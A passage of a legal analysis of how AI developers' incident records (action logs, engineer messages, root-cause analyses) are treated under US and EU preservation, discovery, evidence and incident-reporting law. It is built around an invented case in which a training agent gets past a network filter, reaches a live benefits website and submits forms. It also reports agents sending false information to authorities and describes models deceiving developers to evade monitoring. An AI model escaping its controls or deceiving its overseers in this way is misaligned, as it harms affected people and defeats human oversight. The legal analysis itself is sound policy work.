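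- If the company intended to deprive the other side of the record, the judge may tell the jury that it may or must assume the record was unfavourable. The judge may even dismiss the case or enter judgment against the company.

Before this version of the rule took effect in December 2015, some courts let juries assume that lost records would have hurt the company that lost them, even if the company had only been negligent. The committee rejected that approach because a record lost by accident might have helped either side. It also thought that fear of severe sanctions was making companies spend too much on keeping everything.

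Suppose the developer's hold notice omits action logs and the March log is deleted on 18 June. If the network filter kept its own record of the blocked attempt, the claimant has a substitute and the judge should take no further action. If it did not, the claimant may be able to tell the jury about the deletion. The judge may impose the most severe sanctions if a manager read the engineer's message and allowed the deletion so that the claimant would never see the log.

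Under a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, a person who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not yet begun.

### Google's deleted chats

Google had the opposite problem from OpenAI, because its system kept too few records. The video game company Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over the terms of its Play app store. Google's internal chat tool deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned the history setting on. Google told the employees under the litigation hold to save relevant chats, but it left automatic deletion on and let them decide which chats were relevant.

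In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve employees' chats and had intended to keep them from the other side. The evidence included surviving messages in which employees asked one another to turn chat history off before discussing sensitive subjects. He ordered Google to pay some of its opponents' legal fees. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic on every claim, though nobody can say how much the instruction influenced the verdict.

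Judge Amit Mehta responded differently to much the same practice in the US government's case over Google's search business. In August 2024 he declined to impose sanctions because they would not have changed his decision, but he warned that a company that leaves employees to identify and preserve relevant evidence does so "at its own peril".

An AI developer could easily repeat Google's mistake. Its engineers may discuss an escape in a chat tool that deletes messages within days, long before a lawyer hears about the escape. A legal hold that relies on each engineer to change a setting is much weaker than one that switches off deletion centrally.

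### Claiming work product fixes a date

A developer that claims work-product protection for a document is asserting that it anticipated litigation when the document was prepared. This comes close to admitting that its duty to preserve records had already begun.

In *Sanofi-Aventis v. Glenmark* (2010), a patent case in New Jersey, drug companies claimed work-product protection for documents from early 2006 but argued that they had no duty to preserve evidence until later. The judge ruled that they could not claim the protection for that period and also deny the duty. A federal court in New York reasoned similarly in *Siani v. State University of New York at Farmingdale* (2014).

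In the invented case, the developer might claim work-product protection for a root-cause analysis dated 14 June. The claimant would reply that the developer therefore expected a lawsuit by then, yet let the March log disappear four days later. If the developer answers that it did not expect a lawsuit until her lawyer wrote in August, it weakens its claim to protection for the analysis. Rutter's lost its work-product claim partly for this reason.

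The memo to counsel doesn't create this difficulty, because attorney-client privilege doesn't depend on an expected lawsuit. For the analysis, the developer's best course is to issue the litigation hold by the day its lawyers commission it, though the hold alone won't prove that the analysis is work product.

### How much an opponent can demand

Federal Rule 26 allows discovery of unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

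AI developers hold nearly all the relevant information, which will often weigh in favour of the people suing them when a court decides what must be disclosed. The cost of producing the material may weigh in the developer's favour. One night's action log is small, but the logs of every training run over six months may be enormous and contain other people's data.

Judges in the OpenAI litigation dealt with this problem by ordering the company to produce a sample of users' conversations. The news organizations asked for the conversations after the dispute about preservation, and on 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that in December she refused to reconsider.

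OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of that size, but then wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) calls this approach cherry-picking. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. It adds that Judge Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order.

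Removing identifying details is the weakest of these safeguards. A commentary in TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Chat logs are especially vulnerable because people describe their own lives in them. The protective order limits who can try to identify people from the logs, but does not make the data anonymous.

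The claimant in the invented case could use the ruling to ask for a random sample of other runs, to find out how often the agent tried to reach live websites. The June log covers only one run. If the agent made an attempt in one run out of a thousand, a sample of 20,000 runs would contain about 20 attempts, and it would be hard to argue that the June escape was unforeseeable. If the sample contained no attempts, the developer might use it to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

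A company that uses its own tests as evidence may have to disclose the unsuccessful ones. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers wanted witnesses to testify about prompting Anthropic's chatbot. Cox and Dabdoub report that in December 2025 the court ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs, including failed attempts, that their investigators and witnesses had used in an investigation after they sued. Prompts that lawyers had drafted but no witness had used remained protected. If the developer told a jury that it had rerun the agent a hundred times without an escape, the claimant could ask how many other runs it had left out.

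### What employees write

Engineers' messages are often easier to obtain than their employers expect. Favro describes an October 2025 ruling in which the court ordered OpenAI to produce most of the withheld material from several internal discussions of model training, safety and technical risks. In one exchange, employees considered not following legal advice. Those messages were not privileged because the employees had not said what the advice was.

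An engineer who finds a failure should record what she saw, when she saw it and what she has not yet checked. A note such as "The agent reached the live site at 02:14; I have not confirmed why the filter let it through" is useful to her colleagues and fair to the company. "We were negligent" is a legal conclusion that may be wrong, and the plaintiff's lawyers would show it to the jury. Moving the conversation to disappearing messages is worse than writing either statement, because after *Epic v. Google* a plaintiff could present the move itself as evidence of intent.

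### From protective order to public trial

Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can issue a protective order that limits who may read a record and how they may use it. Developers will usually want one for source code, security details and users' data.

The protection weakens when a party files the record with the court, because the public has a right of access to court records. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), car owners and Chrysler had filed documents about an alleged defect under seal, and a safety organization asked to see them. The Ninth Circuit held that a party needs "compelling reasons" to keep documents secret when they accompany a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits. The trial judge had required only good cause, a lower standard. A root-cause analysis could therefore become public before trial if the claimant attached it to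 such a motion.

At trial, the judge decides which records the jury may see. The rule against hearsay excludes many out-of-court statements, but it will rarely keep out an engineer's message. When an opponent uses what employees wrote about their work, the rules treat it as the company's own statement. Because software wrote the action log, the party offering it must instead show, through testimony or a written certificate, that the logging system produces accurate records.

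### Repairs and the reports behind them

After the June escape, the developer installs a fixed list of permitted addresses and an alarm. The claimant wants to tell the jury that the company could have done this earlier. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops her from using these changes to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is mainly meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault.

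Rule 407 has important exceptions. If a witness for the developer testifies that no filter could have stopped the agent, the claimant may use the new filter to contradict him. She may also use it to prove that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that. The rule covers only repairs made after the harm, so it would not exclude evidence that the company had tightened its filter after the March near miss and loosened it again in May. It also limits only what the jury sees, so the claimant can still obtain records of the repair in discovery. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's, for example, does not apply to strict product liability claims, in which the plaintiff need not prove carelessness.

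The root-cause analysis that led to the repair gets much less protection than the repair itself. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the Tenth Circuit allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer ran after a crash. It reasoned that a test is not a remedial measure because it only reveals a flaw and doesn't correct it. The First Circuit took the same view of a manufacturer's analysis in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), even though the analysis had led to a repair. The Ninth and Fifth Circuits have also distinguished investigations from the repairs that follow them.

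This reading fits the words of the rule, because an investigation alone does not make another accident less likely, but its practical effect is odd. The jury may not hear that the developer installed the list of permitted addresses, but it may read the finding, far more damaging than the repair, that a team loosened the filter in May and forgot to restore it. If the rule is meant to encourage companies to fix what went wrong, protecting the repair but not the investigation works against that purpose, because it gives them a reason to repair without investigating thoroughly.

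Some judges draw the line elsewhere. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the Ninth Circuit treated a police department's internal disciplinary investigation as a remedial measure. A judge may also remove an analysis's recommendations, which describe the repair, and admit the rest. The five documents would probably fare as follows in a federal lawsuit:

| Document | Preservation | Discovery | Trial |
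|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Most at risk from automatic deletion | Available for the June run, and perhaps a sample for other runs | Admissible if someone shows that the logging system is reliable |
| March message | At risk if the chat tool deletes messages | Available | Admissible, and strong evidence that the company knew of the danger |
| Timeline | Must be kept, including drafts | Usually available | Likely to be admissible against the developer |
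| Root-cause analysis | Must be kept even if the developer claims privilege | Depends on privilege | Rule 407 probably excludes the repair but not the findings |
| Memo to counsel | Must be kept | Withheld, with basic details disclosed | Excluded unless the developer waives privilege |

### Disclosure under the EU's product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) introduces a narrower form of discovery than the American one for people harmed by defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU corrected the error in May 2026.

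Under Article 9, a claimant must first bring a case and present enough facts and evidence to make it plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant can also demand evidence from the claimant. Courts must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential.

Under the directive's introductory recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, a defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. A company could therefore have to write a timeline of an incident even if it had not already made one. Under the recitals, courts should also protect legally privileged material and prevent unspecific searches for irrelevant information.

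Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the recitals, such a breach includes failing to build in the logging that the law requires. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

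The presumption for withheld evidence applies even if the defendant didn't intend to deprive the claimant of it, so in this respect the directive is stricter than Rule 37(e). But the presumption covers only evidence the defendant still has, and the directive contains no general duty to preserve records before a lawsuit. A developer that deleted its logs a year earlier might therefore escape the presumption, although the claimant could argue that the missing logs made her case excessively difficult to prove. National courts will have to settle this.

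The directive also treats repairs differently from Rule 407. A court may take a recall or similar safety measure into account, but it may not find a product defective solely because the company later released an update.

The claimant who lost her benefits probably could not use the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. The agent was also still in training, so the developer may not have placed it on the market or put it into service. If a released version of the agent erased a customer's family photographs, however, he could seek the action log, the engineers' messages and the timeline. He could probably obtain the root-cause analysis too, unless national law made it privileged, but he would have a much weaker claim to the memo to counsel.

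### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and many countries were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported in the autumn that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 countries, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress. Latvia's parliament passed its law on 29 October, according to Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret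 existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Germany's law, published on 27 October, goes further than the directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities. If a third party refuses, the court may impose penalties but does not presume a defect. The law also lets a court appoint an expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, and initially allows only the other side's lawyers to see the results. The German parliament did not adopt a proposed explicit ban on fishing expeditions, which are broad searches for evidence that might support a claim.

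The directive does not apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland must implement it under the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September. The Law Commission advises on legal reform in England and Wales. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under UK law. English courts already require parties to disclose documents in many civil cases. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear many large commercial disputes, a company that knows it may face a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents, including by suspending deletion.

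A separate Italian law might help the claimant in the invented case. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that covers contractual and other civil claims for damage caused by the use of an AI system. If she makes a plausible case, including a link between the system's output and her loss, the court may order the developer or a third party to disclose system logs, risk-management documents and information about human oversight. If the developer refuses without good reason to hand over documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, the court may treat the facts she alleges as admitted.

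## Reporting duties and the protection a report receives

A reporting law requires the developer to describe an incident to a public authority without being asked, whereas the claimant in the invented case has to ask for the developer's records. The report is a new document, often written within days, in which the company describes its own failure. Unless a statute prevents it, a journalist may be able to request the report from the authority, a plaintiff can seek it in discovery, and the authority can use it to penalise the company.

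Legislators can deal with each of these risks separately. They can exempt reports from public-records requests, bar their use in court, stop authorities from using them for enforcement, and let a company keep legal privilege over a document it submits. California, New York and the European Union have done little beyond keeping some reports confidential. Two bills in Congress would go further, but a third, the most detailed federal bill, would not.

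### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

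- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

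The June escape fits none of these, because a five-week delay in benefit payments is not a bodily injury and the agent did not deceive anyone at the company. Only the fourth kind can occur without harm, so California will receive reports of disasters but rarely of the smaller failures that come before them.

A report under SB 53 need only give the event's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it plainly, and indicate whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to include a root-cause analysis. The state can pass reports to other agencies, the legislature and the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without names.

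SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. A journalist therefore can't obtain the state's copy through a records request, but a plaintiff can still request the developer's copy in discovery. The statute does not bar anyone from using a report in court or for enforcement, and it does not address privilege. It also sets no retention period for the logs and messages on which a report is based.

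New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote much of it in early 2026 to match California's law, and its definition of a critical safety incident follows California's closely. But its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

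If the June escape had injured someone, both California and New York would have required a report. The agent escaped on the night of 10 June, so the reports would have been due by 25 June in California and by 13 June in New York. The developer didn't finish its root-cause analysis until 14 June. A report written within 72 hours will often contain guesses that turn out to be wrong. If the developer first blames the agent and later finds that a team had loosened the network filter, a plaintiff can show the jury both accounts and suggest that the developer was covering up its mistake.

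### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both cover "serious incidents", which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also covered events that "might have led" to such harm, but the final definition excludes these near misses.

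Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that help authorities decide who receives public benefits. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or caused a widespread infringement of EU law. It can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

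The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves evidence of the failure, which US law protects only if the company can reasonably anticipate litigation. An engineer who wanted to retrain a failed benefits system the next morning would have to wait until the company had informed the authorities.

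These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems that summer. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so in practice its duties will not apply until those dates either.

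Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

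The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A signatory sends its first report within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

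The Code requires far more than California does. Signatories must include a root-cause analysis and describe any related patterns, which can include data on near misses. They must also keep their documentation for at least five years. If a model had caused a serious incident in June, the AI Office could therefore learn about the March near miss, which would not have required a report by itself.

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Outsiders can request documents from the Commission, but it can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Act does not bar the use of incident reports in court or for enforcement, and neither Article 55 nor Article 73 deals with privilege. In a product liability case, a national court could order the developer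 to disclose its own copy of a report. The United Kingdom has no comparable reporting law for AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The House referred it to committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

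The bill borrows California's list of critical safety incidents but drops two of its injury requirements, so theft of a model's weights or "loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control. The June escape might qualify if the developer's model was large enough, since the agent acted on an outside website until an engineer stopped it. The March near miss probably would not, because the network filter worked.

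A developer would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, again counting from when it had enough facts for a reasonable belief. It would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public could also file reports, so the benefits office could give the government its own account of the June escape. That would give the developer good reason to report accurately.

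Section 4 offers incident reports some confidentiality. The Under Secretary must set up a way to submit them "confidentially" and must limit access to staff who need to know. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also leaves states free to enforce general laws, such as bans on deceptive business practices, and does not stop them from using the reports as evidence.

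Section 5(r) protects a different set of documents much more clearly. The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the government, to assess their safety practices. Section 5(r) exempts the resulting "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers only material that the Under Secretary receives under section 5, so it does not cover the incident reports that companies submit under section 4. No other clause exempts incident reports from disclosure, keeps them out of court, limits their use in enforcement or preserves privilege.

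A developer could still ask Commerce to withhold an incident report under the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that exemption to information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The word "confidentially" in section 4 might provide that assurance. But the developer would have to make this argument each time someone requested a report. It would also have no comparable federal argument for the copies held by state attorneys general, which state public-records laws would govern.

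A requester could also challenge section 5(r) because it cites the Freedom of Information Act only as a whole. Since 2009, the Act has required new statutes that create exemptions to cite the paragraph that allows them. A court might honour section 5(r) anyway, because Congress can depart from its own earlier rules. Adding the citation and extending the clause to section 4 would take a few words.

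After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment of the developer. Because the two sections differ, the government's copy of a root-cause analysis would be exempt from public requests if the assessors attached it to their report, but that exemption would not apply if the developer attached the same analysis to its incident report. The bill would not keep the analysis from a plaintiff in either case. The verification organisations, by contrast, would receive broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by the models they had assessed.

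Section 9 would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In California, the bill would therefore replace a reporting duty that has a clear public-records exemption with one that has none. California's attorney general could receive the federal report, but the state's exemption covers reports filed under state law.

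### The Moran and Warner bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, would offer much stronger protection. The House referred the June 2026 text to committee. Developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as risky would have seven days to report certain events, including a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, even if nobody had used them.

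The bill covers near misses, but only when luck prevented the harm. A developer would report an event that was likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, if it was averted "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The March event would not qualify because the developer's own filter stopped the agent. With this limit, the government would not receive a report every time a safeguard works, but it also would not learn how often agents were testing the safeguards, which was the most important information from the March event.

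The March event might still be reportable as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, since the attempt itself counts. That would depend on whether the agent was trying to get past a restriction or merely looking for a missing web page. The reasoning trace might show which, if the developer had saved it.

Under the Moran bill, nobody could obtain a report through the Freedom of Information Act or a state records law. Submitting a document would not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. A plaintiff could not obtain the report in discovery or use it as evidence against the developer that submitted it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, but they could use it to respond to a danger. Commerce could still impose a penalty of up to $2 million a day on a developer that failed to report.

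The ban on use in court also covers material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. This would not protect the action log, the March message or the timeline, because the developer already had them or wrote them for other reasons. It also would not protect a root-cause analysis that engineers used to repair the network filter. Under the bill, people can still establish liability with information "obtained independently of the report". The claimant could not use the report itself, but she could still prove her case with the other documents.

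The limit on enforcement is harder to apply. Suppose the developer reports that a team loosened the filter in May, and the Federal Trade Commission then demands the filter's change history. The history existed before the report, but the agency knew to ask for it only because of the report. The bill does not settle whether the history counts as independent. If it does, a good investigator could easily get around the protection, but if it does not, a company could make it much harder for any agency to act on a serious violation by reporting it early.

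The ban on using reports to "regulate" a developer creates a similar problem. If several reports showed that companies kept failing to restore their network filters, Commerce could respond to the immediate danger, but a developer could argue that a permanent rule requiring better filters was an improper use of its report. The ban protects companies from the consequences of reporting honestly, but it may also prevent the government from acting on what it learns.

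Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that the U.S. Senate referred to committee, would set up voluntary reporting. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could tell NIST about confirmed or suspected incidents, and NIST would publish suitable cases in a database. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. Many near misses would count because the definition doesn't require actual harm.

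The bill would require NIST to identify causes when it reviews a report, consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, and conceal the identities of those affected unless they agree to be named. Submissions would be exempt from public-records laws, and a developer could share a privileged analysis without waiving the privilege. But the bill does not bar the use of submissions in court or for enforcement, so a plaintiff could still obtain an unprivileged report. Because reporting would be voluntary, companies worried about lawsuits might choose not to report.

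The following table compares the laws and bills. "Silent" means that the law or bill contains no specific rule for incident reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Moran bill | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Much as in California | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident, with fewer injury requirements | Listed model behaviour, security breaches and dangerous capabilities | Voluntary |
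| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 7 days, or sooner for imminent danger | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce | NIST |
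| Near misses | Only some deception by models | Much as in California | No | Not alone, but the Code asks for related data | Some thefts and losses of control without harm | Yes, if only luck prevented harm | Yes, if risk materially increased |
| Retention of incident records | Silent | No general period | At least 6 months for automatic logs | At least 5 years under the Code | Silent | Silent | Silent |
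| Public-records exemption | Yes | At least the general one for trade secrets | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information | Silent | Yes | Yes |
| Bar on use in court | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes, in cases against the developer | Silent |
| Bar on use in enforcement | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes, with exceptions | Silent |
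| Privilege preserved | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | Yes |

### The White House's demand and the federal guidance

While these bills are pending in Congress, the White House has begun to demand reports without a statute. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's AI policy. That month, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent false information to public bodies, the Force told AI companies in a statement to report incidents immediately. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

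According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Force described notification and repair as a national security duty. The Force also expects companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Its statement listed no penalties for companies that report late or fail to repair the damage.

A White House statement cannot by itself create a legal penalty, an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, or a privilege that courts must respect. Agencies can still use their existing powers, however. Companies therefore face strong pressure to report but have no statutory assurance about what will happen to their reports. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the Force's leaders, which gives companies reason to worry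 about enforcement as well.

The rules may change soon. The Force must send its recommendations to the president within 120 days, by February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force's head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory reporting. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. He also told them, about AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". A company could take the second remark as a reason to be less candid.

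The voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October asks developers to meet their legal reporting duties first, then share further information with centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want to hear about "SI control incidents", including those that harm no one. The National Law Review summary gives examples other than hacking, such as moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

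The agencies also want reports of what they call an "SI control near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident when one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. An event counts whether luck or a safeguard prevented the incident. The March event would probably count, since the same attempt succeeded once the filter was loose.

As the National Law Review notes, the guidance does not address privilege. Companies are also asked to explain their agents' actions as well as list the systems the agents compromised. NIST needs the explanation to learn from an incident, but it is also the part that a company's lawyers are most likely to want to keep private. Reports that also describe a cyberattack may qualify for protection under separate cybersecurity laws.

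According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will study how companies should share and report information about AI incidents, including technical evidence. It also plans to update its general incident-response guidance and may revise its logging guidance. Guidance can standardise what reports contain, but only a legislature can control how plaintiffs and prosecutors use them.

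### Why giving a report to a regulator can waive privilege

Suppose the developer's lawyers commissioned the root-cause analysis and it is privileged. Commerce asks for a copy and promises to keep it confidential. The developer wants to give Commerce the analysis and still withhold it from the claimant. This is called selective waiver, and most federal appeals courts that have considered it do not allow it.

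The main exception is *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), from the Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states. Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate claims that it used a secret fund to bribe other companies' purchasing agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed the law firm's report, and Diversified handed it over. A company that believed its own employees had taken bribes then sued Diversified and asked for the report. The court ruled that Diversified had waived the privilege only for the Commission. It feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate themselves.

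The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators said that a former colleague had stolen privileged documents and sent them to DC Comics. The lawyer asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them copies. The prosecutors promised not to share the documents with outsiders unless the law required it. DC Comics then argued that the heirs had lost the privilege, and the court agreed.

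The judges reasoned that attorney-client privilege exists to help people speak freely to their lawyers. Selective waiver would encourage them to speak freely to the government, which may be useful but is not the privilege's purpose. The prosecutors' promise did not change this. The heirs also argued that they had handed over the documents under a grand jury subpoena, but the court replied that they had asked for the subpoena and had not claimed privilege when they could have.

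By this reasoning, the form of the White House's demand may affect whether a company that complies keeps privilege over the documents it sends. A company may be able to keep the privilege if it objects and then hands over a document under real compulsion, but that will be much harder to argue if it sends the document in response to a press statement or voluntary guidance. Even a mandatory reporting law may not preserve the privilege if it requires only facts and the company chooses to attach its lawyers' analysis.

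A confidentiality agreement usually doesn't preserve privilege either. In *In re Qwest Communications* (2006), Qwest, a telecommunications company, had given prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under written agreements. The Tenth Circuit held that shareholders suing Qwest could obtain the documents. The court doubted that companies needed selective waiver to cooperate, since Qwest had cooperated even though most courts had already rejected the doctrine.

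That answer is fair for a company trying to avoid prosecution, which gains a great deal by cooperating, but it is less convincing for a near miss. If the developer says nothing about the March event, no agency is likely to find out, so the developer gains little by sharing its analysis and could lose the privilege that protects it. The concern behind *Diversified* is therefore stronger for voluntary safety reports than for the investigation in that case.

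Work-product protection is slightly harder to lose. A company can usually share protected material with an ally without losing the protection, but not with an opponent or in a way that makes it much easier for an opponent to obtain. An agency that can fine the company will normally count as an opponent. NIST cannot fine AI developers, so a company might argue that it did not waive work-product protection by sending NIST an analysis. That argument would be weaker if NIST passed the document to the Federal Trade Commission.

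Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits how far a company's waiver of privilege extends. If the developer deliberately gives the root-cause analysis to a federal agency, it loses the privilege in other documents on the same subject only if a judge finds that fairness requires considering them together with the analysis. The memo to counsel would probably remain privileged. The rule's drafters also considered allowing selective waiver but left it out.

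Congress can change this for a particular industry. Banks can already give privileged documents to their federal regulators without waiving privilege against anyone else. The Moran and Warner bills would do much the same for AI incident reports, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

### Reporting facts and withholding analysis

Under current law, a developer can protect its privilege by reporting facts and keeping its lawyers' analysis to itself. It loses little by doing so, because *Upjohn* does not protect facts in any case. For the June escape, it might write:

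"On the night of 10 June, an agent in training opened the live benefits website and submitted fourteen forms before an engineer stopped it. The network filter had blocked an earlier version of the agent from reaching the same website on 20 March, but it allowed the connection in June because a team had changed the filter's settings in May."

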